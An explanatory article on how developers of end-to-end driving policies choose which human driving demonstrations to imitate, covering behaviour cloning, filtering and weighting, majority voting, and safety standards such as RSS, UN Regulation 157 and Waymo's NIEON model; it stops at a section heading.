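# Choosing which human drivers and demonstrations a driving policy should imitate

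## Learning to drive from fleet recordings

In imitation learning, a neural network learns to drive by copying demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving, and engineers write few or none of the driving rules by hand. The network is called a policy, a function that takes what the car observes (camera images, its own speed, the planned route) and returns what the car does next. Developers usually store and select demonstrations as clips of a few seconds to a minute. They take these clips from fleet logs, the recordings that customers' cars or test cars send back in ordinary use.

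A fleet log records whatever its drivers did. Some keep a long gap and stop at every stop sign, some tailgate, and even the careful ones sometimes drive badly. Anyone who trains a policy on the log therefore decides, if only by default, which demonstrations should count and how much. Making that choice deliberately is called curation.

### From hand-written rules to imitation

Copying human drivers is an old idea. In the "end-to-end" approach, one network turns camera images directly into driving commands. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024), a post for the driver-assistance company Mobileye, traces this approach to a 1989 project called ALVINN. For most of the time since, companies instead built a chain of separate modules to detect other road users, predict where they would go, and plan the car's path using rules written by engineers.

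The planning rules turned out to be the weak part. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) points out that road situations vary without practical limit, so engineers can spend years adding rules for rare cases that people handle by intuition. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021) makes the same criticism and comes from Wayve, a London company that had pursued learned driving since 2017. The paper likens the planning module to the expert systems of earlier AI, large collections of hand-written rules that failed in cases their writers had not foreseen. In 2024, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network, first on city streets and then, as Fortune (2025) reported, on highways at the end of September.

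### The behaviour cloning loss

The basic form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised training. Each recorded step supplies a situation s and the action a that the human took in it. The policy, written π, assigns a probability π(a | s) to every action it could take in that situation. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to

maximise Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over every recorded step of every clip. (The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is this sum with a minus sign.) Because of the logarithm, raising the probability of the human's action from 0.01 to 0.1 gains as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so a policy pays dearly for treating something a human did as nearly impossible.

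The formula has no term for whether an action was legal or safe, what happened ten seconds later, or who was driving. A clip of someone running a red light adds the same kind of terms to the sum as a clip of someone stopping for it. The policy that scores highest therefore reproduces the actions in the log, good and bad, in the proportions in which they occur there.

Current models produce their output in more elaborate ways, but the target is the same. Some write the planned path as a string of tokens, much as a language model writes words. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) describes the first training stage of these models as maximising the likelihood of the recorded tokens.

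(Correction: the last sentence names its source twice. It should read: "Some write the planned path as a string of tokens, much as a language model writes words, and *Devil is in Narrow Policy* describes their first training stage as maximising the likelihood of the recorded tokens.")

Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from the chipmaker Nvidia, uses flow matching, for which *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the equations. Training blends the recorded action a with random noise ε to get (1 − t)ε + ta, where t varies from 0 to 1. The network receives the blend and is trained to output a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded action, so here too the recorded action is the only standard of correctness. In the car, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the directions the network outputs until it reaches an action.

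### One formula for filtering, weighting and conditioning

Curation needs two additions to the behaviour cloning formula, a weight w on each term and a label c that the policy receives as an extra input:

maximise Σ w · log π(a | s, c)

This is plain behaviour cloning when every w is 1 and every clip has the same label. Filtering sets w to 1 for the clips a developer keeps and to 0 for the rest. Weighting lets w take other values, so some clips count more than others. Conditioning leaves w at 1 and varies the label c, which might mark a driver as calm or brisk. The developer or the passenger then chooses a value of c when the car drives.

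An invented log of ten clips, each containing one decision, shows how the results differ. In clips 1 to 9, a car approaches a stop sign at an empty junction. The drivers in clips 1 to 3 stop completely, and those in clips 4 to 9 roll through at 9 km/h. In clip 10, a cyclist suddenly rides out and the driver brakes hard. The drivers in clips 1 to 4 are labelled "calm", and those in clips 5 to 10 are labelled "brisk".

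Tesla had to take rolling stops out of its training data, according to an account by Elon Musk that Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz cite.

If the policy is flexible enough to treat each combination of situation and label separately, the formula's solution gives each action a probability equal to its share of the total weight for that combination.

| Method | Setting | Chance of a full stop at the empty junction | Response to the cyclist |
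|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | w = 1 throughout | 3/9, or 33% | Brakes hard |
| Filtering | w = 0 for rolling stops and hard braking | 3/3, or 100% | No example left |
| Weighting | w = 0.25 for rolling stops and hard braking | 3/4.5, or 67% | Brakes hard |
| Conditioning on "calm" | w = 1, clips 1 to 4 carry the label | 3/4, or 75% | No example with this label |
| Conditioning on "brisk" | w = 1, clips 5 to 10 carry the label | 0/5, or 0% | Brakes hard |

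With the filter, the policy learns exactly the right behaviour at the stop sign but loses its only example of braking for the cyclist, because a rule against hard braking removes drivers who have just avoided a collision along with careless ones. With weighting, clip 10 counts for only a quarter, but the policy still brakes with certainty, since no other clip shows that situation and the quarter cancels out. In this idealised setting, a weight matters only relative to other weights in the same situation, so a situation's only clip has the same effect at any weight above zero. A real network shares its parameters across situations, and errors in a low-weight situation count for less in training, so the policy does become less accurate there.

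Weighting also keeps more of the data than filtering does. The effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) is about 6.6 clips for the weighted log and 3 for the filtered one.

Conditioning discards no data, but it makes choosing the label the hard part. The calm policy still rolls through a quarter of the time because the driver in clip 4 rolls through and is labeled calm based on general temperament, not that particular action. The clips also don't show a calm driver meeting the cyclist. A network would probably apply what it learned from the brisk driver in clip 10, since the two cases look alike to the cameras, but the formula does not guarantee this.

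The form of a policy's output also affects what it learns. A policy that outputs a single speed and is trained to minimise squared error learns the average of the drivers' speeds. On clips 1 to 9 that average is 6 km/h, but none of the nine drivers crossed the junction at that speed. Token and flow-matching models avoid this by representing several distinct actions, which also lets them reproduce the bad ones accurately.

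### Why small errors compound

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations that human drivers got into, but once the policy is driving, its own actions affect which situations it meets. Suppose it drifts slightly towards the kerb. People seldom drive there, so the log has few examples of what to do next, the policy's next action is a little worse, and the car moves further from anything in the data. NVIDIA gives this as the reason training against recordings alone leaves a gap between training and deployment. In the worst case, the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in familiar situations, and at every step after its first error. The expected number of errors over T steps is then roughly εT²/2, compared with εT if errors had no after-effects. At ten steps a second and one error in 10,000 steps, a minute of driving gives about 18 errors instead of 0.06. Coverage,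 the range of situations and responses in the data, therefore matters as well as the quality of the driving, because the policy needs examples of drivers correcting a car that is slightly out of place.

Real policies vary in how close they come to the worst case. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a small policy that learned from about 3.3 hours of driving by a simulator's autopilot. It drove for hours without a collision and sometimes returned to the road after large deviations, although its data contained no demonstrations of recovery. There was no other traffic, which makes the task much easier. The training runs also began from slightly varied positions, which may have taught the policy some of the corrections. The paper proposes a comparison with policies trained without that variation.

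### What companies add to imitation

Many developers now follow imitation with reinforcement learning. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence of behaviour cloning on a curated set of good driving, then reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases. They justify the second stage by arguing that a policy trained to drive like people tends to inherit human limits and biases.

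Nvidia has published the most detail. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) calls imitation "only a proxy" for the expert's underlying goals, and adds reinforcement learning after supervised training. In a sample reward from Nvidia's guide to the later Alpamayo 1.5, progress has a weight of 1, a collision −10 and leaving the road −5. Distance from the recorded trajectory has a weight of only −0.01, so the reward only weakly encourages the policy to follow the human driver. Developers use these cloud-based teacher models to derive smaller models for the car.

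Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has moved furthest from human recordings. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on high-quality manual driving, but that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual data. A learned "critic" flags poor driving in the driverless logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on. Waymo still uses explicit rules as well. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws.

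Wayve still relies on human drivers, many of them professionals. Much of its data comes from its own chauffeurs and safety drivers, and more comes from the delivery vans of partners such as Asda and Ocado, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, also lists dash cams and carmakers as sources. He describes filtering the data for unusual events and for situations that the current system handles badly. These criteria select for coverage, so a clip can pass whether or not the human in it drove well.

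Tesla and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto use recordings of their customers' driving, so they have much less control over who is driving. Li Auto chooses which owners to learn from, while Tesla grades individual clips. In its *Article 39* submission, Tesla tells regulators that its network imitates safe, high-quality human driving.

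## Random mistakes and shared habits in the driving population

Selecting drivers or clips takes work and throws away data, and it may not be necessary. Comma.ai, a start-up founded by the programmer George Hotz, makes Openpilot, free driver-assistance software that people install in their own cars. Zaleski (2017), in *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car*, reported that the company had collected more than a million miles of driving from 73 Openpilot users and more than 1,000 people with its dash-cam app. At first it trained on all these everyday drivers without selecting among them. Observers worried that average drivers would teach the software to drive unsafely. Hotz answered that the system would grow smarter as the data grew.

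That answer is weak, since a log ten times as large holds the same share of bad driving. Hotz gave a better one two years later in *George Hotz*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He theorized that good drivers form a cluster because they are all good in the same way, while bad drivers scatter around it because they are bad in different ways. A network trained on all of them then learns what the majority does. Hotz said that comma.ai had seen some data to support this, but he gave no figures. He also said the company would eventually "probably have to filter" anyway.

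If the theory holds, a policy that imitates everyone could drive better than any single person in the log, because every driver makes mistakes but in any given situation most are not making one.

### Mean, sampled and most probable actions

Whether this works depends on how the policy picks its action. It can output the mean of the human actions it has learned for a situation, a random draw from them, or the most probable one.

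A policy trained on squared error learns the mean of the drivers' behavior, which can be dangerous as well as atypical. If some drivers pass a parked van on the left and others on the right, the mean path runs into the van. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) gives a similar example with left and right turns. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) reports that recent planners instead produce a set of candidate paths and choose among them.

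In practice, the mean may do less harm than in the van example. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, trained flow-matching policies for robot arms and compared random samples with the mean of 64 samples. With the mean, success fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% on kitchen tasks and from 80% to 76% at hanging up a tool. Even in a position where the arm could equally well go left or right, the samples all went to one side. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, also found few situations in standard robot simulations with a real choice between distinct actions. Driving probably involves more of these choices, such as whether to turn before or after an oncoming car. But for much of a drive the car follows its lane, where the mean is close to the one sensible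 action.

Sampling actions avoids the van, but the policy then repeats mistakes as often as people make them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that plain sampling can never beat the best teacher if all teachers face the same situations equally often. The trained policy's probabilities are then the average of the teachers' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest one.

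Always taking the most probable action avoids this limit. If nine drivers in ten brake in time, the policy always brakes in time. Engineers can also choose a middle ground between sampling and always taking the most probable action by adjusting a setting called temperature, written τ. Sampling at temperature τ usually means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With two actions at 60% and 40%, the policy takes the likelier one 60% of the time at τ = 1 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.1, and this share approaches 100% as τ approaches 0. Adjusting the temperature is easy for a policy that outputs its path as tokens. A flow-matching policy produces only samples, so finding its most probable action takes extra work, such as drawing many samples and choosing from the largest cluster.

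### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They drew on about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next character of the written game record. They limited each model's training data to games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. They did not give the models the rules, a view of the board or a reward for good moves. To rate each model, they played it against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, with 100 games at each. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

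At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and blunder in different places.

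The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. In positions that recur often enough to compare, players in the 1500 set chose more similar moves than players in the lower sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that 1500-rated players fall short of 2000-rated players mostly because of weaknesses they share.

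The main question for driving is whether ordinary drivers are good drivers who make random mistakes. Most people drive for years without a serious crash, which may put them closer to the 1500 group, who are competent but share weaknesses. This is a guess from an analogy, and it could easily be true of some skills, such as giving way, and false of others.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, simulated experts who each got some of the facts right and others wrong, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled its answers at temperature 1, it got close to 20% right.

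The simulation draws each expert's errors independently, so it confirms the arithmetic of voting but cannot show whether real people err independently. Abreu and colleagues themselves note that non-experts often have the same misconceptions.

### When most drivers make the same mistake

Three invented situations show how voting affects different kinds of error. On a bend where the right speed is 50 km/h, each driver independently errs 10% of the time, with equal chances of going 10 km/h too slow or 10 km/h too fast. At a stop sign, 80% of drivers roll through at 9 km/h and the rest stop. At a parked van, 60% pass 2.5 metres to the left of its centre and 40% pass 2.5 metres to the right.

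| Situation | Mean action | Sampled action | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend, 10% independent errors | 50 km/h, correct | Wrong speed 10% of the time | 50 km/h, correct |
| Stop sign, 80% roll through | Crosses at 7.2 km/h | Rolls through 80% of the time | Always rolls through |
| Parked van, 60% left and 40% right | Hits the van, 0.5 m left of centre | Passes safely on either side | Always passes safely on the left |

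Taking the most probable action makes the policy better on the bend than the human drivers it imitates, but worse at the stop sign. One in five of those drivers stopped at the sign, and the policy never does.

The error rate alone does not determine which of these happens. The simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues were wrong 80% of the time, as are the drivers at the stop sign. But the experts' wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, none as common as the right answer, while the drivers all make the same mistake.

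An error can also be regular in one person and still be outvoted. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes models fitted to single players. They predicted a player's blunders better than a model of the whole population did, and other players were less likely to make those blunders. Similarly, a driver's habit of braking late for roundabouts can be outvoted if other drivers don't share it.

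Chess again offers some evidence on how often people's errors coincide. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced nine networks, called Maia, that predict human moves, each trained on players in one rating band. Their makers, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each network plays above the level of its band. They compare it to a committee whose members average out their individual mistakes. *Maia-2* (2024), which presents a later version, similarly reports that bad moves are harder to predict than good ones because they are more random.

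Yet when a human makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25% of the time. Voting would keep those blunders because they are the moves the model rated most likely, so imitating the majority might remove roughly three quarters of such blunders at most. Some milder biases also survive. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia, like human players, has a marked preference for captures and checks.

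The 25% probably does not carry over to driving, because habits like rolling stops seem more likely to be shared than chess blunders. Chess players blunder in hard positions that they may never have seen before, whereas drivers repeat rolling stops every day at easy junctions, can see others doing the same, and seldom face consequences.

### "Common and incorrect"

Mobileye's two leaders, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, have turned this problem into an argument against end-to-end driving. In *Are we on the edge of a "ChatGPT moment" for autonomous driving?* (2023), they asked whether the approach was sufficient. In their later slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, they describe behaviour cloning as maximising P(y | x), where x is the video and y is the path a human would take. They argue that this objective favours what is "common & incorrect" over what is "rare & correct", and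 give three examples: drivers who slow down at a stop sign without stopping, "rude drivers" who cut in line, and reckless drivers.

The best solution to the training objective keeps the log's ratio of 80 rolling stops to 20 full ones, so the objective itself doesn't favor the more common behavior. That preference appears when the policy outputs only its most probable action. With this correction, the argument holds for rolling stops.

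It is less convincing for rude and reckless drivers, who are a minority in most places. A policy that samples would sometimes copy them, but a policy that follows the majority would usually ignore them, except in situations that mostly bad drivers get into. Suppose 100 drivers approach a busy exit, 90 join the back of the queue, and 10 drive past it and push in at the front. The log then contains, beside the front of the queue, only those 10 and perhaps two others who changed their minds and drove on, so pushing in is the most probable action there. A policy that follows the majority would have joined the queue earlier and would rarely reach that spot, but a late change of route could put it there.

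Abreu and colleagues have a theorem that bears on this. When two teachers a and b meet different situations, a policy trained on both can beat both only if

average of (r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b) > 0

where r is how well each teacher does in a situation and g is the share of that situation's data that comes from each. In words, teachers must supply more of the data where they are better. That is plausible for lawyers writing about law. On the road it can run the other way, since tailgaters supply most of the examples of driving very close to the car in front.

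Mobileye has an interest in the conclusion because it sells a rival design, but that doesn't affect the stop-sign arithmetic, which anyone can check. Its system separates sensing from planning and uses explicit safety formulas to tell correct driving from incorrect. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also point out that developers of language models add human ratings for the same purpose.

Hotz said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that "the definition of driving is what humans do when they drive." By that definition, a habit that most drivers share cannot be a fault. Regulators disagreed about rolling stops in Tesla's case.

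### One recording per scene

The examples so far have assumed that many drivers face the same situation, but a real driving log records only one path per scene, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out. The network therefore combines drivers' choices across scenes that it treats as similar.

Chess has the same difficulty, because nearly every position is new after about 15 moves. Zhang and colleagues argue that their models handle this by representing similar positions in similar ways, and judging by the ratings, this seems to work well enough. It can fail if the network gives similar representations to scenes that call for different actions. For example, a few local drivers may know to slow down at a junction with a hidden side road. If that junction looks like an ordinary one in the camera images, the policy will copy the majority of drivers, who don't slow down.

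Voting also works better when there are more recordings of similar scenes. Suppose each driver errs 10% of the time and, in the worst case, all errors are the same. With one recording, the policy learns the wrong action 10% of the time. With three, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with eleven, only 0.03%. Voting therefore works best in everyday traffic and does little for the rare events where a mistake does the most harm.

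Training makes this worse. Mobileye's *Why learning from data gets harder in the tail* explains that an input with probability p gives a useful signal in only about pT of T training steps. At p = 0.00001, only about ten steps in a million help the network learn that input, and the updates from the rest add noise. A network can therefore fail to learn how most drivers respond to a rare event, even when they respond correctly.

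### How much selection a shared habit needs

Imitating all drivers is a reasonable way to remove lapses such as a late brake, a wobble in the lane or a misjudged gap, provided the policy takes the most probable action and the log contains many similar scenes. It cannot remove a habit that most drivers share, or a fault that is the most common response to a particular situation. To correct those, a developer needs to select which drivers or demonstrations to imitate, or use another signal such as a rule, a reward or human ratings.

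Filtering the clips and taking the most probable action also work better together. Suppose 80 of 100 clips of the stop sign show rolling stops, and a filter removes 80% of those and none of the full stops. That leaves 16 rolling stops and 20 full ones. A policy that samples its actions would still roll through 44% of the time, while one that takes the most probable action would always stop. But a slightly weaker filter would reverse that result. If it removes only 70% of the rolling stops, 24 remain, and the policy that takes the most probable action always rolls through.

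## What counts as good driving when there is no reward function

A filter can remove rolling stops only if someone has decided that they are faults. That decision is easy because traffic law requires a full stop. Deciding whether a driver merged too boldly or slowed too late is much harder, and developers use imitation partly to avoid writing a formula for these judgments.

Choosing among demonstrations is less demanding than designing a reward function, because a selection standard only has to rank what people actually did, while a reward function has to score anything the policy might try. A policy rewarded only for smoothness can earn the maximum reward by staying parked, but picking the smoothest of several recorded drives through a junction still picks a driver who got through it. Some standards that would make terrible reward functions can therefore be useful for selection. Developers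 can judge a clip by its outcome, how the car moved, traffic law, the opinion of human judges, or comparison with a reference driver.

### Driver, act and result

"Good" can describe a driver, an act or a result. A good driver tends to drive well over time. A good act is a sensible choice given what the driver could see at the time. A good result means nobody got hurt. Someone who reads a text message while passing a school has driven badly even if nobody gets hurt. Stopping at a red light is still a good act if a van then hits the car from behind.

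Behaviour cloning copies actions, so facts about the driver or the result matter only as evidence about the actions. A driver's good record is evidence that their clips are good on average, but it's weak evidence about any particular clip. A good result may be due to luck, which is a problem for any method that weights clips by outcome.

What the driver could see also differs from what the cameras recorded. Suppose a driver notices a child with a ball on the pavement, and slows down ten seconds later beside a row of parked cars. If the clip starts in between, it shows someone slowing for no visible reason. A grader may mark this down, and a policy can't learn from the clip what the driver was responding to.

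### Crashes and near misses

Under an outcome standard, a clip is good if it contains no crash or, in a stricter version, no near miss. Crash data come from impact sensors, police reports and insurance claims. Detecting near misses requires knowing the distance and closing speed between the car and everything around it.

Crashes are far too rare to judge one person's driving by. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK Department for Transport's consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would need 5,670 years to cover that distance. The department decided against a numerical safety target partly because early deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, and because crash figures arrive only after the government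 has had to decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

Near misses are more common than crashes, and some simple measures track danger. The European Commission tested two of them on driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. Given one random crash and one random stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and time to collision did so 83.2% of the time. These measures are useful, but normal clips outnumber crashes so heavily that most of the clips a developer flags this way would still be normal. A short distance also doesn't show which driver closed the gap.

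### How the car moves

A process standard is based on smoothness, headway (the gap to the car in front, usually in seconds) and choice of speed. Its data are the easiest to collect because speed and acceleration come from the car's own sensors, and headway needs only a forward camera or radar.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is a numerical example of such a standard. It covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, where the software drives and the person may look away. For cars, the minimum following gap rises from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h. During a lane change, the system should aim for no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration beyond what the bend causes.

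These numbers describe the car's motion but not the reason for it. The reason may matter little over a year of driving, since someone who brakes hard every day probably isn't avoiding a child in the road each time. But in a single clip, it can determine whether braking hard was good or bad driving. Process measures are therefore better for judging drivers than clips, and insurers' safety scores use them to judge drivers.

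### Traffic law and the safe following distance

Judging whether recorded driving was legal requires both the recording and the rules that applied there, including speed limits, signs, lane markings, the state of each traffic light and any exceptions. The United Nations regulation requires lane-keeping systems to obey the traffic rules of the country they are driving in, and the first of the UK's ten draft principles sets out the same expectation.

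Some rules are easy to check, such as a speed limit. Others use words like "safe distance", which a program can't check until somebody supplies a number. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that Mobileye introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), supplies one. A following distance is safe if the rear car could avoid a collision whatever the front car did. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating, because its driver hasn't reacted yet. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) sets out the resulting formula, which in simpler notation is

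d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear driver takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car can brake no harder than B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

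The choice of braking values in the safe-distance formula largely determines who counts as a tailgater. For illustration, suppose both cars travel at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 8.3 + 0.3 + 39.0 − 17.4 = 30.2 metres, slightly more than the 26.7 metres in the United Nations table. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the distance drops to 17 metres, and at 8 m/s² it drops to 11 metres.

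RSS also requires cars to respond when the distance between them becomes too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which verifies parts of RSS mathematically, describes this "proper response" as an evasive manoeuvre. A following car must brake until the gap is safe again. When choosing demonstrations, a filter on distance alone would drop both the tailgater and the careful driver whom another car has just cut in front of. A filter that checks whether the rear driver then restored the gap would keep the careful driver.

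RSS is designed to ensure that a car never causes an accident, which is a narrower goal than driving well. In its *CAV safety benchmarking report* (2021), the standards body BSI similarly argued that mathematical rules that guarantee collision avoidance miss some of what people mean by good driving, while official guidance for human drivers is too vague for engineers. It suggested combining the two.

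### Ratings by people

Human judges can take the reason for an action into account, but to see that reason they need video, a map, the movements of everyone nearby and enough time to study them. Passengers can rate drivers more cheaply and report discomfort well, but they often don't notice when the driver nearly hits a cyclist.

In Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), raters scored paths that a car could take. The paper released 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving. Raters watched the whole clip and marked the moment when the critical event became visible. A prediction model generated up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrowed these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters picked three, at least one of them appropriate, and scored each from 0 to 10.

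Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency, such as hesitating. They may deduct extra points when a path has several faults. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path. Read literally, the scale is strange, because a path whose only fault is a collision keeps 8 points. Raters probably don't apply it that way, but Xu and colleagues do not report how closely two raters agree on the same path, so it is hard to tell how much a score depends on the rater.

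The scores of the three paths then determine the grade of any new path. A policy gets a path's full rating if it stays within 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways of that path after three seconds, and within 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. The limits are tighter below about 40 km/h. Outside them, the rating is multiplied by 0.1^(e − 1), where e is the error divided by the permitted error. Suppose raters scored a path 10, and a policy is 5 metres behind it after three seconds but within the limits after five. The policy gets 10 × 0.1^0.25 = 5.6 at three seconds and 10 at five, for an average of 7.8. Its final score is the best it gets against any of the three paths, with a minimum of 4.

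Because of this minimum, a path close to one that raters scored 2 gets 4 points, the same as a path unlike any they looked at. The score can be used to identify good driving near the rated paths, but not to distinguish bad paths from unusual ones.

Xu and colleagues compared this score with the usual measure for imitation, the average distance from the path the car took in the recording. The recordings mix manual driving with driving by Waymo's software, so the recorded path isn't always a human's. Across 19 models that outside teams submitted, the two measures correlated only mildly. WayNet's average error of 2.8 metres was among the lowest, but its rater score was much lower than most. HMVLM had a larger error than many models but a rater score near the top.

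These clips were chosen to be rare and difficult, so the two measures may agree better in ordinary traffic. Still, the result is a problem for plain imitation, because a model can follow the recorded path closely and still make a bad choice when it matters, and a good choice can follow a different path.

### The careful and competent driver

A reference driver standard compares driving with what a particular kind of driver would have done. A developer can use real drivers, which requires recordings of suitable people in similar situations, or a model of a driver, which requires numbers for its reactions and a reconstruction of the scene.

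Under UN Regulation 157, a lane-keeping system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation bases the line between preventable and unpreventable collisions on the "simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver". *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes an earlier wording, "skilled and attentive". The regulation offers two driver models as guidance for three motorway situations: a car cuts in, a car ahead brakes, or a car ahead changes lane and reveals something slower.

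One of these models describes a driver who only brakes. The driver notices a lane change once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and needs 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). From 60 km/h, if the braking builds up evenly, the car travels 19 metres before the brakes act and 42 metres in total before it stops. So if the car ahead moves over and reveals a stationary one, the collision counts as preventable when the stationary car is 45 metres away but not when it is 40 metres away.

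The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase for a much wider purpose. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. According to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for human drivers. The *Automated vehicles* consultation, which opened in June 2026, proposes choosing "equivalent". It describes this as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

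The draft defines the standard through behaviours, without a model or a crash rate. The behaviours include controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to the conditions. The department reasons that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible, but only crash data can confirm it. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

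Under the tenth draft principle, human driving data used to judge a vehicle's safety should be "sufficiently representative of GB drivers who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". This is close to a rule for curation, although it covers safety evidence and doesn't directly govern training data. Where a habit such as the rolling stop is common, meeting this standard requires someone to select the drivers who follow the traffic rule.

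In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems, which requires them to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The working paper behind GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let each manufacturer explain how it determines what counts as such a driver. A manufacturer may use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and should select its data on human drivers appropriately. Manufacturers would therefore keep much of the choice of whom to learn from.

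### A driver who never looks away

Waymo built a more demanding model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already watching the danger when it develops. In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) point out that no such person exists, because everyone sometimes looks away to adjust a control or reach for something.

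NIEON's response time comes from recordings of people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. It increases linearly with the time the surprising event takes to unfold, so the model reacts faster to sudden events. Waymo can shift this line up or down, which is much like choosing a different percentile of attentive drivers, and it sets a stricter level for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. For each conflict, Waymo simulates the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the best outcome, although a human would have to choose without knowing which maneuver would work best.

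Waymo's software must do at least as well as NIEON on the number of both collisions and serious-injury events. It can do worse in individual scenarios, but not across any group of similar conflicts, so good results with cars can't make up for poor results with cyclists. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it replaced the driver responding to someone else's mistake. This supports using NIEON as a demanding standard, but it doesn't show that NIEON is 84% safer than an ordinary driver, because the comparison includes only situations in which someone died.

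Nobody can record NIEON's driving, but a developer could compare its responses with those of human drivers in recorded emergencies and keep the clips in which the human responded about as well. NIEON can't help choose clips from the rest of a trip, because it only reacts to conflicts that others start.

### A child, a lorry and a merge

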